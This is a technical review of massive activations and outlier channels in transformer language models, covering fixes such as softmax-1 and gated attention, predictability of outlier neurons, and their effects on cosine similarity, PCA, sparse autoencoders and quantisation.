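| Change | Parameters | Perplexity | Size of outliers | Attention sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| softmax-1 and OrthoAdam (Kaul and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | 13.4 → 13.3 | first-token kurtosis 1,657 → 3.1 | first token receives most attention in 64.8% → 3.3% of cases |
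| no standard normalisation layers (He and colleagues) | 7 billion | about equal loss | kurtosis over 600 → under 10 | – |
| SOAP (He and colleagues) | 125 million | 15.40 → 14.80 | kurtosis 61.4 → 5.1 | – |
| gated attention (He and colleagues) | 125 million | 15.40 → 14.99 | kurtosis 61.4 → 28.8 | – |
| gated attention (Sun, Canziani and colleagues) | 7 billion | – | largest value 3,818 → 186 | 46.0% → 6.4% of heads |
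| extra normalisation after each block (Sun, Canziani and colleagues) | 7 billion | 10.1 → 9.8 | largest value 3,818 → 520 | 46.0% → 44.7% of heads |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of normalisation (Sun, Canziani and colleagues) | 7 billion | 10.1 → 10.0 | largest value 3,818 → 153 | 46.0% → 61.0% of heads |
| V-scale (Chen and colleagues) | 1 billion | mixed, similar overall | first-token vector clearly shorter | kept |
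| fixed feed-forward input weights (Mukhopadhyay and colleagues) | 1.28 billion | 14.21 → 13.67 | largest value 2,270 → 681 | – |

The kurtosis figures are not comparable between papers. Kaul and colleagues compute kurtosis for each token, so a bell curve gives about 3. He and colleagues first average each channel's size over all tokens, which gives 1 if all channels are equally large. This second measure is also very sensitive to massive activations. If one channel is 2,000 on a single token out of 4,096 and every other value is about 0.2, the result is roughly 3,000 out of a possible 4,096.

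The model built by He and colleagues has no standard normalisation layers, so it needs other safeguards. It scales down each block's output, and it normalises only the queries and keys to stop attention heads from putting all their attention on one token. At 1.2 billion parameters, it matched an ordinary model over 90 billion training tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version was trained on only 6 billion tokens, so the comparison at that size covers just the beginning of a normal training run.

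Giving attention heads another way to do nothing often prevents outliers. Sun, Chen and colleagues prevented massive activations in GPT-2 by adding an extra key and value to each head, and An and colleagues traced the benefit to the scaling of the attention output. A learned sink score is a version of softmax-1 that lets training choose the number added to the denominator. According to *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), it reduced the first token's share of attention to 0.5% in a model with 124 million parameters. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the learned score takes 34% to 48% of the attention.

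Gates have given less consistent results. Gating removed most sinks in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' models, but in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, both models with only a gate kept their first-token sink. The effect of a gate also depends on the training recipe. In tests by He and colleagues, a model with an earlier gate design had a kurtosis of 4.5 with the original settings, compared with 25.6 for an ungated model. Without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the gated model's kurtosis rose to 28.8.

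The gradient account could explain why the model with Dynamic Tanh has more sinks but much smaller activations. Tanh flattens out for large inputs, so it blocks gradients at fairly moderate values, and extreme activations would not be needed. However, nobody appears to have measured the gradients in that model.

### Artefact or needed function?

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations are an artefact of the architecture or something the model needs. Those who consider them an artefact point out that many changes reduce them with little or no loss of performance. Others argue that the model needs them because trained models collapse when they are removed, and because they may help limit over-mixing or regulate gradients.

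*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, June 2026) tested one version of the artefact explanation. The residual stream has to serve as working memory and also hold the final answer. Massive activations might be a workaround that keeps something stable in a vector that every block can alter. If so, giving the answer a separate place should make them unnecessary.

Vemula therefore built models with two streams. Blocks can write to and erase from one, the scratch stream. The other, the protected stream, only accumulates material copied from the scratch stream through a learned map and a gate. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from the protected stream alone. The table shows the results for models with 290 million parameters. Concentration is the size of the largest channel on the first token divided by its average size over all tokens.

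| Stream | Largest channel relative to the median channel | Concentration on first token | Layers in which the same channel is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 | 92% |
| standard model with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 | 50% |
| two-stream model, scratch | 17.8 | 2.63 | 50% |
| two-stream model, protected | 7.0 | 3.36 | 58% |
| two-stream model, protected, with a penalty on frequent copying | 6.3 | 4.69 | 96% |

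The outlier reappeared in the protected stream. It was smaller than in the standard model but more concentrated on the first token, and penalising frequent copying made it more concentrated still. The model with 160 million parameters gave a similar result, with a concentration of 3.04. Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the outlier in whichever stream its answer is read from, which favours the explanation that the outlier serves a function, though the experiment can't show which one.

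This conclusion may be wrong, because the standard model had no clear massive activation to remove. Its largest channel was no larger on the first token than elsewhere, which makes it an outlier channel. Even a concentration of 4.69 is tiny compared with LLaMA2-13B, where the same measure would be over 1,000 in a passage of 4,096 tokens. The model may also have copied the outlier instead of rebuilding it, since the protected stream receives its contents from the scratch stream and the outlier was in channel 22 in both. Testing a copying map that leaves out channel 22 would help to show which happened.

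The training runs were also limited, because each model was trained with only one seed and the larger models reached a perplexity of about 56, worse than the smaller models' 41. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that a separate answer stream is enough to remove outliers. But attention heads still read from the scratch stream and had to distribute all their attention, so any need for a sink remained.

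Vemula also cites a proof that transformers with ordinary softmax need attention sinks for certain tasks, in which a head must act only after a trigger. The proof doesn't show that massive activations are necessary, since models with V-scale or Dynamic Tanh have strong sinks but much smaller activations. A massive activation can be useful in an ordinary model and still be replaceable, because its function depends on the model's softmax and normalisation.

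The evidence is stronger that the outliers' alignment with single channels is an artefact. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models learned just as well without aligned outliers in the residual stream, and OrthoAdam with softmax-1 removed nearly all of them without making predictions worse.

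## Can an outlier neuron be predicted from the other neurons?

How well an outlier neuron can be predicted from other neurons depends on what one wants to predict. It should be possible to tell quite reliably from other activations which tokens have a massive activation, and its size varies so little that the average is already a good guess. However, a predictor can look almost perfect overall and still completely fail to predict how the same channel varies on ordinary tokens.

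No published study appears to have tested this directly by regressing outlier channels on the rest of a model's activations. The available evidence is indirect and comes from the mechanism that produces the spikes and from studies of redundancy among neurons. Illustrative calculations with invented numbers can help interpret this evidence, but they are not measurements of a real model.

### What there is to predict

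The usual measure of success is R², the share of a quantity's variance that a predictor accounts for:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction / variance of the quantity)

A perfect predictor has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an R² of 0.

In LLaMA2-7B, the largest massive activation averages 2,557 over passages of 4,096 tokens, with a standard deviation of 141. Suppose it occurs on one token per passage, and the channel's values on all other tokens average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between that token and the others then contributes about 2,557²/4,096, or 1,596, to the channel's variance. Variation in the size of the massive activation across passages contributes 141²/4,096, or about 4.9, and variation among the other tokens contributes about 1.

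| What varies | Share of the channel's variance |
|---|---|
| whether a token spikes | 99.64% |
| how large the spike is | 0.30% |
| the value on ordinary tokens | 0.06% |

A predictor that identifies the token with the spike, predicts 2,557 there and predicts zero everywhere else would have an R² of 0.996. It would not explain any of the differences between spikes or any of the channel's values on the other 4,095 tokens.

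For outlier channels, R² can mislead in the opposite direction, by being low even when predictions are close in absolute terms. Channel 667 in XLNet averages 180 over ordinary text. If its standard deviation were 10, guessing 180 for every token would typically be off by only about 6%, but the guess would have an R² of zero because R² counts only variation around the average.

### A worked example

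If a channel spikes to 1,000 on one token in 1,000 and is otherwise zero, with random noise of variance 1 added on every token, the spike accounts for 99.9% of the channel's variance. The indicator S, which is 1 on spike tokens and 0 on the rest, has variance 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999, so the spike contributes 1,000² × 0.000999 = 999. The noise contributes 1, for a total of 1,000.

Now take an ordinary neuron whose noise also has a variance of 1 and whose average value is higher by 3 on spike tokens. That is a shift of three standard deviations, which would be easy to see in a plot. With a single linear predictor, R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. The covariance is 3 × 1,000 × 0.000999 = 2.997, and the neuron's own variance is 1 + 3² × 0.000999 = 1.009, so

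R² = 2.997² / (1.009 × 1,000) ≈ 0.009

One hundred such neurons with independent noise do much better. Their average still shifts by 3 on spike tokens, but its noise has a variance of only 1/100:

R² = 2.997² / ((0.01 + 0.009) × 1,000) ≈ 0.47

A second channel that spikes to 1,000 on the same tokens, with its own independent noise, has a covariance of 999 with the first:

R² = 999² / (1,000 × 1,000) ≈ 0.998

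(The correlation between the two channels, which is the square root of R², is 0.999.)

These figures apply to linear prediction, which multiplies the predictor by a fixed slope. The slope would need to be 333 to turn a shift of 3 into a spike of 1,000. With 100 neurons, that slope would also turn the average's noise of 0.1 into errors of about 33 on the other 999 tokens. The best compromise is a slope of about 158, which predicts about 474 on spike tokens and is typically wrong by 16 on the other tokens.

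A threshold rule avoids the compromise by predicting a spike only when the average of the neurons is above a cut-off. With 100 neurons, the average is near 3 on spike tokens and near 0 on the others, so a cut-off of 1.5 is 15 standard deviations from both, and the rule is almost never wrong.

| Predictor | R² of a linear prediction | R² with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| one ordinary neuron | 0.009 | 0.18 |
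| average of 10 ordinary neurons | 0.08 | 0.999 |
| average of 100 ordinary neurons | 0.47 | 0.999 |
| second spike channel | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Ten ordinary neurons are enough to detect nearly all of the outlier neuron's spikes, even though a linear regression on them would explain only 8% of its variance. A low linear R² therefore doesn't show that the other neurons lack information about the spikes.

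The assumption of independent noise favours the linear prediction. If the noise of every pair among the 100 neurons had a correlation of 0.1, the noise variance of their average would be 0.109 instead of 0.01, and the linear R² would fall from 0.47 to 0.08. A cut-off would still find nearly all the spikes.

The rarity of spikes also makes some common measures of success useless. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which describes a method for predicting a feed-forward neuron's activation from the text, notes that most neurons fire on very few tokens. Always predicting that a neuron won't fire would therefore score very well. In the worked example, that prediction is right on 99.9% of tokens but misses every spike.

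False alarms are the other problem with rare events. With one ordinary neuron and a cut-off of 3, the rule catches half of the spike tokens but also flags 0.135% of the ordinary tokens. In 1,000 tokens, it raises 0.5 correct alarms and 1.35 false ones on average, so only 27% of the flagged tokens are spikes. The share of spikes a predictor finds and the share of its alarms that are correct would be more informative than accuracy or R².

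### Which tokens will spike?

In principle, a token's own channels always contain enough information to predict the outlier. The feed-forward block that produces the spike processes each token separately, so its output is an exact function of the one vector it receives. This holds even when the spike depends on earlier text, as with the two full stops in the summer and winter sentence. Their vectors must already differ when they reach the spike layer, and that difference determines which one spikes. The practical question is how many channels a predictor needs and what function of them it should use.

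In some models, one channel may be nearly enough to predict the outlier neuron. In the earlier example from LLaMA-3.2-1B, any cut-off between about 2 and 8 on the gating channel would have separated the token that spiked from the other four. But this channel could look like a poor predictor in a linear regression. If it replaced the ordinary neuron in the worked example, with an average of 8.8 on spike tokens, an average of zero on the rest and a standard deviation of 1, its linear R² would be only 0.07. Using the square of its value as the predictor would raise R² to about 0.72, and using whether the value exceeds 5 would raise it to 0.999.

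With switch-like amplification, the spike grows roughly with the square of the gating channel, so moderate channel values produce almost no spike and a straight line fits the relationship badly. If a linear regression predicts outliers poorly, the reason might only be that the relationship is nonlinear.

The published evidence on the gating channel tests the mechanism better than it tests prediction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* compares the average inputs for the first and second tokens of random sequences and picks the channel where they differ most. A channel chosen this way is bound to separate those tokens well. The first token was also always the one that spiked, so any channel that marks the first position would have passed the same test. A fair test would choose the channel and cut-off using some texts, then apply them to new texts that also contain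 spikes on full stops or line breaks. The paper acknowledges that several channels may be needed to explain the spikes in a few models.

The result also depends heavily on which neurons count as "the other neurons". A regression that includes all the hidden units of the spike layer will reproduce their contribution to an outlier channel exactly (R² = 1), because that contribution is a weighted sum of the units. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, unit 1417 should come close to this on its own, because it produces nearly all of the spike. Throughout the middle layers, the same channel one layer earlier is also an almost perfect predictor, because the residual stream carries the value along. A more interesting test would leave out the units that produce the spike, the same channel in other layers and the other spike channels.

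Most of the remaining ordinary neurons would help little, because many spikes depend more on a token's position than on its content. A neuron that responds to medical text, for example, can't identify the first token, since a text on any subject has one. Neurons whose activation depends on position would be more useful. Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons in GPT-2 medium, concentrated in the first three layers. A regression on a random sample of neurons could easily miss them and so make spikes look less predictable than they are.

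Position can even make the neurons unnecessary. To sort neurons by what they respond to, the same researchers used a version of R² for yes-or-no labels such as "contains a digit":

variance explained = 1 − ((1 − β) × V₀ + β × V₁) / V

β is the share of tokens that have the label, V₁ is the neuron's variance on those tokens, V₀ is its variance on the others and V is its total variance. In the worked example, the label "spike token" leaves a variance of 1 in each group, so it explains 1 − 1/1,000, or 99.9%, of the total variance. In a model like LLaMA2-13B, where only the first token spikes, the label "first token" should explain almost as much without using any activations. Models such as LLaMA2-70B, where spikes on later tokens depend on the context, would be a harder test.

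### How large will the spike be?

Once we know that a token spikes, we can predict the size of the spike well by guessing the average, with a typical error of 1% to 6% in the two smaller LLaMA2 models.

Other spike channels should improve on this, because the ratios between them barely change within a model. Suppose two channels usually have magnitudes of 2,622 and 1,547. If the smaller one is 1,624 on a new token, about 5% above its usual value, the larger one is probably about 5% above its usual value too. How much of the remaining variation this removes is an open question. Ordinary channels seem less promising. The block that produces the spike has thousands of inputs, but the spike's size depends mainly on the component of the whole input vector along one direction.

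Normalisation changes the prediction problem because it makes the other entries depend on the spike. In the earlier vector whose other 999 entries are plus or minus 1, doubling the spike from 1,000 to 2,000 raises its normalised value by less than 0.04%, from 31.607 to 31.619, but roughly halves the normalised values of the other entries.

After normalisation, the spike's value is therefore almost useless for working out its original size. The ordinary entries are more useful because they shrink more when the spike is larger. If we knew that their typical size was 1 before normalisation, we could infer a spike of about 1,000 in the first case and 2,000 in the second. In a real model, their original size would also vary from token to token, so the estimate would be rougher.

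Regressions on normalised vectors can also produce perfect results that are purely arithmetical. RMS normalisation (before the learned gains) fixes the sum of the squared entries at d, the number of channels. The magnitude of any entry therefore follows exactly from all the others:

|xᵢ| = √(d − sum of the squares of the other entries)

The result is even more misleading with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean so that the entries add up to zero. Each entry then equals minus the sum of the rest, so a linear regression of any channel on all the others would have an R² of 1, whether or not the channel is an outlier. The learned gains and biases change the coefficients but not the perfect fit. To learn anything about the model itself, one would have to use the residual stream before normalisation or leave out some of the channels.

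### How does the channel vary on ordinary tokens?

Leaving the first token of each passage out of a dataset can change the prediction task without anyone noticing. If the two spike channels in the worked example spike only on that token, removing it lowers the R² between them from 0.998 to zero, because only independent noise is left.

Research on activations commonly leaves out the first token. This often makes sense because that token is so unusual, but conclusions drawn from the remaining tokens then don't apply to massive activations.

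In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models to learn the overall distribution of a language model's activations. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from examples, and can then generate new ones by starting from pure noise. The training data was one billion residual stream vectors from Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters. The vectors came from a middle layer, where massive activations are normally present, but the researchers excluded the BOS token, where most of a Llama 3 model's massive activations would be. They also standardised the activations to zero mean and unit variance, so an outlier channel that is large on most tokens looks much like any other channel in the training data.

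Both steps keep outliers from dominating the training. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the massive activations reach about 400. If one occurred in every document of 2,048 tokens and the channel's other values had a standard deviation of 1, it would raise the channel's standard deviation to about 8.9. After standardisation, the spike would still be 45 standard deviations from zero, while the ordinary values would have a standard deviation of only about 0.11. The model would then get very little training signal about how that channel varies on ordinary tokens. The researchers avoided this problem by leaving out BOS, but their model can't have learned much about when a massive activation occurs.

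The results for ordinary tokens are encouraging. In one test, the researchers mixed real vectors from the larger Llama model with equal parts of random noise, denoised them with the diffusion model and put the results back into Llama. Llama's loss rose by only 0.051. If the channels were independent and normally distributed, no method could recover more than half of each channel's variance from such a mixture. The small rise in loss suggests that the diffusion model uses relationships between channels to recover what the noise obscured. But the test doesn't measure how well the model restores any particular channel, and a channel can be restored badly without much effect on the loss. The diffusion model also treats each token separately, so it can't use the activations of neighbouring tokens.

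Macocco and colleagues found that many outlier channels in the last layer rise or fall with the frequency of the word the model is about to predict, so these channels should also partly predict one another. If 36 outlier channels each had a correlation of 0.6 with word frequency and shared nothing else, frequency would account for 36% of each channel's variance. A linear regression of one channel on the other 35 would then reach an R² of about 0.34, and adding more such channels could not raise it above 0.36.

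An outlier channel's large average value is probably easier to predict than its variation. *VISIT* (2023) reports that in a GPT-2 model, each of the last six layers has at least one feed-forward neuron that is among the 100 most active of 4,096 on more than 85% of tokens. These neurons have a few exceptionally large output weights, which help produce the outlier channels. A neuron that is almost always active can account for a channel's large average value, but it can account for the channel's variation only if its own activation varies with the channel.

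### Do neurons duplicate one another?

If a network contains many copies of the same neuron, each copy should be easy to predict from the others. In their study of GPT-2 models, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token and seem to be duplicates. Massive activations often occur at BOS, so these neurons would help to predict where one occurs.

It isn't obvious why a network needs so many similar neurons when one neuron with larger output weights could do the same job. The researchers suggest that weight decay may favour spreading a computation over several neurons, or that some of the neurons are left over from earlier in training. The neurons might also respond similarly to common inputs but each respond to different rare ones, or they might work as an ensemble whose independent errors average out. When the researchers compared the neurons'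 weights, they found very few literal duplicates, which favours the last two explanations.

In either case, the group would predict spikes better than any single neuron in it. A neuron that responds to both BOS and some rare phrase would give a false positive whenever the phrase occurred, but the other 104 would mostly stay inactive. In the worked example, 100 noisy neurons predict much better than one for the same reason. The group would only help predict which tokens spike, though, because neurons that all respond to BOS carry no information about how an outlier channel varies on other tokens.

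Earlier work seemed to show far more widespread redundancy. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) grouped the channels of BERT and XLNet by how strongly their values correlated over about 44,000 tokens of text. They kept one randomly chosen channel from each group and trained classifiers on them for tasks such as labelling parts of speech or judging sentiment. They could remove 85% of the channels in BERT and 92% in XLNet without losing accuracy.

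This doesn't show that the remaining channels could reconstruct the ones removed. The 85% and 92% figures come from a distance limit of 0.7, where the distance between two channels is 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation. Channels could therefore be grouped with an average correlation of only about 0.3, at which one channel accounts for just 9% of another's variance. A regression on many channels might do much better, but the researchers didn't test this. The classifiers probably kept their accuracy because the tasks need only a small part of the information in the channels.

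With a stricter distance limit of 0.3, about 95% of the groups contained only channels from the same or neighbouring layers. Some of this similarity comes from the architecture, because the residual stream carries each channel from one layer to the next with limited changes. The method also does not use a channel's average value, so it gives no special weight to an outlier channel that is large on every token.

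In the more recent *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of feed-forward neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions, rather than neurons whose values correlate. They estimated each neuron's influence on the predicted next token for ten million prompts, then linked neurons that were influential together more often than expected from how often each was influential individually.

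One group of six neurons makes the model follow the article "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. The researchers switched off all other neurons in the six layers involved, except four that are influential on a large share of prompts, and then removed members of the group. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities don't change and grows the more they change.

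| Neurons kept from the group of six | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| all except the two in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| none | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest on its own, but removing it makes little difference as long as the other five are present. Shilov and colleagues call this *redundant voting*. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

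Two neurons can support the same prediction even if their activations differ a good deal, so a neuron that others can replace is not necessarily predictable from them. A neuron can also be indispensable even if its value is easy to predict. For example, LLaMA2-7B collapses without its massive activations, although their values hardly vary. The groups are still weak evidence of predictability among ordinary neurons, because neurons in the same group tend to matter on the same prompts. They are not direct evidence about massive activations, because the researchers examined only the last token of each prompt, and the most reliable spike token is the first. Before testing the groups, the researchers also removed 17 neurons that were among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. Those 17 would be natural candidates if any feed-forward neurons in this model supply a steady outlier channel,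 but this is speculation.

Rare words provide another example of neurons that work together. *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) replaced the activation of each neuron in the last feed-forward layer with its average and measured how much the loss changed on uncommon English words. In Pythia-410M, about 1.7% of the neurons had an exceptionally large effect on this loss. The paper reports that these neurons tend to be active together and tend not to be active at the same time as other neurons.

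Rare words differ from spike tokens because they can appear anywhere in a text and usually have no massive activation unless they come first. But the result still matters for testing how predictable a neuron is. If a neuron mostly fires with a small group of partners, those partners should predict it much better than neurons outside the group. A random sample of 100 neurons from that layer would contain, on average, fewer than two of the most influential 1.7%, so a neuron could look unpredictable only because its partners were missing from the sample.

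## How do outliers affect methods that measure, explain or compress activations?

A prediction can have a high R² because it matches a few large values, even if it fails to predict the rest. Large values can also dominate other methods that add up squares or products over channels, including cosine similarity, principal components and sparse autoencoders. They cause a related problem for compression, because the largest value determines how finely a computer can store the others.

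### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + … + u_d v_d) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The vectors (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 2, 1) have a dot product of −1 and a similarity of −0.17. If both gain a fourth channel with the value 100, the dot product becomes 9,999 and the similarity 0.999, although the first three channels have not changed. If the fourth channel is 100 in one vector and 0 in the other, the similarity is −0.004.

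An outlier channel, like the shared 100, makes all tokens look alike. A massive activation makes a spike token look unrelated to ordinary tokens but nearly identical to other spike tokens.

Timkey and van Schijndel measured this in 2021 by splitting the average similarity of 500,000 random token pairs into one term per channel. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, the average was 0.98, and a single channel contributed 99.6% of it. A channel with the same large value on every token would raise all similarities about equally, so it could leave the ranking of the pairs intact. They therefore also removed the most influential channel. In the last layer, the remaining channels could explain 82% of the variation in the original similarities for GPT-2, 57% for RoBERTa, 21% for BERT and 3% for XLNet. Removing three channels reduced GPT-2's figure to 23%.

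The channels that dominated the similarities were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. Standardising each channel made the similarities agree better with human judgments of how alike words are.

Standardising works less well for massive activations. As in the earlier example from LLaMA-3.2-1B, a single spike inflates its channel's standard deviation so much that standardising shrinks the ordinary values to a small fraction of their size. Excluding the spike tokens when calculating the means and standard deviations works better.

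### Principal components

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. If a few components account for most of the variance, a few dimensions seem enough to describe the vectors. Li and Subramani counted the components needed in the middle layer of each of their models.

| Model | Channels | Components for 50% of variance | For 70% | For 90% |
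|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 130 | 794 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 240 | 727 | 2,051 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 | 896 | 2,279 |

They connect the single components to outlier activations, and a rough calculation with LLaMA2-7B shows how one direction can account for most of the variance. Channels 1415 and 2533 spike together in a fixed ratio, so they form a single direction. Values of 2,622 and 1,547 on the same token give a vector about 3,044 long. If all other entries have a standard deviation of 0.3, their variances add up to about 369 over 4,096 channels. One spike token in every 128 adds a variance of about 71,800 along the spike direction, or 99.5% of the total. With one in every 4,096, the share is still 86%.

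In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how the first component's share changed when they left out certain tokens. They used Wikipedia text in pieces of up to 128 tokens and recalculated the components each time.

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
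| Llama 3.1 8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

The Llama rows help explain why Li and Subramani needed 2,051 components for a model with large spikes. The dominant component disappears without the BOS token, which they would have missed because they recorded only selected words. This also supports the missing BOS token as the explanation for their low maximum activation in Llama.

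Leaving out the first position does not always solve the problem. It makes little difference in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B, presumably because later tokens spike too. In Llama, later tokens seem to spike instead when there is no BOS. The Gemma result seems to come from padding. If the software pads short texts at the start, BOS is no longer at position zero, so dropping that position often removes only a padding token.

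A component can account for a large share of the variance yet contain little information. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that the first component did not predict how common the current token was (R² of 0.00), while the rest of the vector did (R² of 0.94). The model may still depend on the first component. Setting it to its overall average raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen2.5-7B. With a separate average for each position, the loss was 2.60 in Llama but 4.44 in Qwen. Qwen's later spikes probably don't occur at fixed positions, so an average by position can't reproduce them.

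### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rebuilds an activation vector x from a few learned features. One common design is

features = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

reconstruction = W_dec · features + b

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. An autoencoder for GPT-2 small might keep 32 of its 32,768 features active. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable, so that the active features explain what the vector represents.

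Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that the autoencoders' normalised error was exceptionally low at the first position of a text in the layers of GPT-2 small where the first token's vector is more than ten times as long as the others. Normalised error is the squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average vector. But replacing the model's vectors with the reconstructions in these layers worsened predictions more at first positions than elsewhere.

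Both results can be true because the error is small only relative to the spike. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the spike token's vector has length 3,044 or so, but its ordinary entries alone have length 19. If the squared error is 0.01% of the squared length, the error vector is 1% as long as the whole vector, or about 30. A late block then cancels the spike but not the error, so the model has to predict the next word from ordinary values that are smaller than the error. For an ordinary token of length 19, a squared error of 15% means an error vector about 7 long, which is about a quarter of the spike token's error even though the percentage is 1,500 times as high.

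Gao and colleagues suggest that the large part of the vector matters for predictions at other tokens, not at the first one. Errors in that part could therefore also do harm later in the text. For example, suppose the first token is an attention sink that receives 89% of the attention in a head that should do almost nothing. If a small change in the token's key lowers its attention score by 1, its share falls to 75%, and the share left for the other tokens more than doubles, from 11% to 25%.

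Before training, the same researchers scaled every vector to equal length. Without this step, the squared error of one first token could count as much as that of 25,000 ordinary tokens in the example. Even so, their GPT-2 autoencoders always learned a feature for the first position. Its value was between 14.6 and 14.8 at every first token. The feature was also weakly active on many later tokens, in a way the researchers could not interpret, so about 30% of tokens activated it.

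### When 99.96% is not enough

Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on ten models without rescaling the vectors. To see what the usual score hides, they split the unexplained variance into two parts:

total error = w × error on first component + (1 − w) × error on the rest

Here w is the first component's share of the total variance, and each error is the unexplained fraction of the variance in its own part. In Qwen2.5-7B, w is about 99.9%. The autoencoder reconstructed the first component almost perfectly and explained 99.96% of the total variance, but it left 33% of the variance outside that component unexplained.

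The score also depends on text length. For a published Pythia-160M autoencoder, the total error was 2.4% on pieces of 128 tokens, 6.3% on pieces of 512 and 11.9% on pieces of 2,049. The error outside the first component fell only slightly, from 19.4% to 18.9% and then 17.8%. First tokens make up a smaller share of longer pieces, so less of the variance is easy to reconstruct and the score improves less.

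Spikes can also make the learned features misleading. Researchers often rank features by how much the model's loss rises when they remove each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no close match in a second autoencoder with a different random seed, more than would be expected among 50 features chosen at random.

An autoencoder can build the spike direction from many different combinations of features. Suppose the spike points along the first of two axes and has a size of 1,200. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 1,000, add up to (1,200, 0). Removing one leaves (600, −800) or (600, 800), which halves the spike and adds a sideways error of 800. A second training run may produce a different pair. Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top feature and found that, in the four models they tested, this caused 88%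 to 100% of the damage done by removing the whole features.

Their remedy is to subtract the first component, train the autoencoder on what remains and add the component back afterwards. In the affected models, between 4% and 39.5% of top features recurred in another run before this change, and between 73% and 99.5% did after it. The error outside the first component fell by 33.9% in Qwen2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. In the three models where they counted, a standard autoencoder uses about 63 of its 64 active features on spike tokens to rebuild the spike, so the change frees capacity for the rest of the activation. With an existing autoencoder, one can exclude from the ranking the features that partly point along the first component.

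### How published autoencoders treat spike tokens

According to Delisle and Tan, the Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope collections exclude start, end and padding tokens. This works well for Llama Scope, where the error outside the first component is typically 1.02 times the total error. It works less well for Gemma Scope 2, where the ratio is 2.1, possibly because the Gemma-3 models also have massive activations on punctuation and some ordinary words.

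Qwen Scope, a 2026 collection, instead removes unusually long vectors from the training data. Its developers do not specify the cut-off, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. In the early and middle layers, each cut-off removed about 0.8% of tokens. With those tokens included, one autoencoder for layer 7 had a total error of 102%, which is worse than always guessing the average vector. Without them, its error was 24%.

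An autoencoder that never saw spike tokens in training can therefore be useful on ordinary text and still break the model if it is applied to every token. Delisle and Tan tested this by training their own autoencoders in several ways and replacing every token's vector with its reconstruction. The table gives the language model's resulting loss.

| Model | Standard training | First component handled separately | Long vectors left out of training |
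|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.11 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.20 | 3.18 | 3.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.50 | 2.47 | 2.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.77 |

(All versions use 64 numbers per token. In the middle column, one of them is the first component.)

The autoencoder trained without long vectors was slightly better than the standard one on GPT-2's ordinary tokens. Filtering out these vectors during training is reasonable if users also leave the original vectors of spike tokens in place.

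*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) adds a table with one learned vector per vocabulary entry, so that the features only have to account for the context. Dooms and Wilhelm designed the table to stop autoencoders from using features on common words, but it could also help with BOS. BOS at the start of a text always has the same activation vector, so a single table entry could reproduce it exactly. The autoencoder would still need features for a full stop that spikes in one place and not in another.

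### Quantisation

Quantisation saves memory and computation by rounding numbers to a small set of evenly spaced levels. A common 8-bit scheme uses the whole numbers from −127 to 127, multiplied by a step size:

step = largest magnitude / 127

All numbers that share a scale have the same step, so one outlier makes the rounding coarser for the whole group.

| Largest magnitude | Step | A value of 1 becomes | Values that become zero |
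|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.99 | below 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 | below 0.39 |
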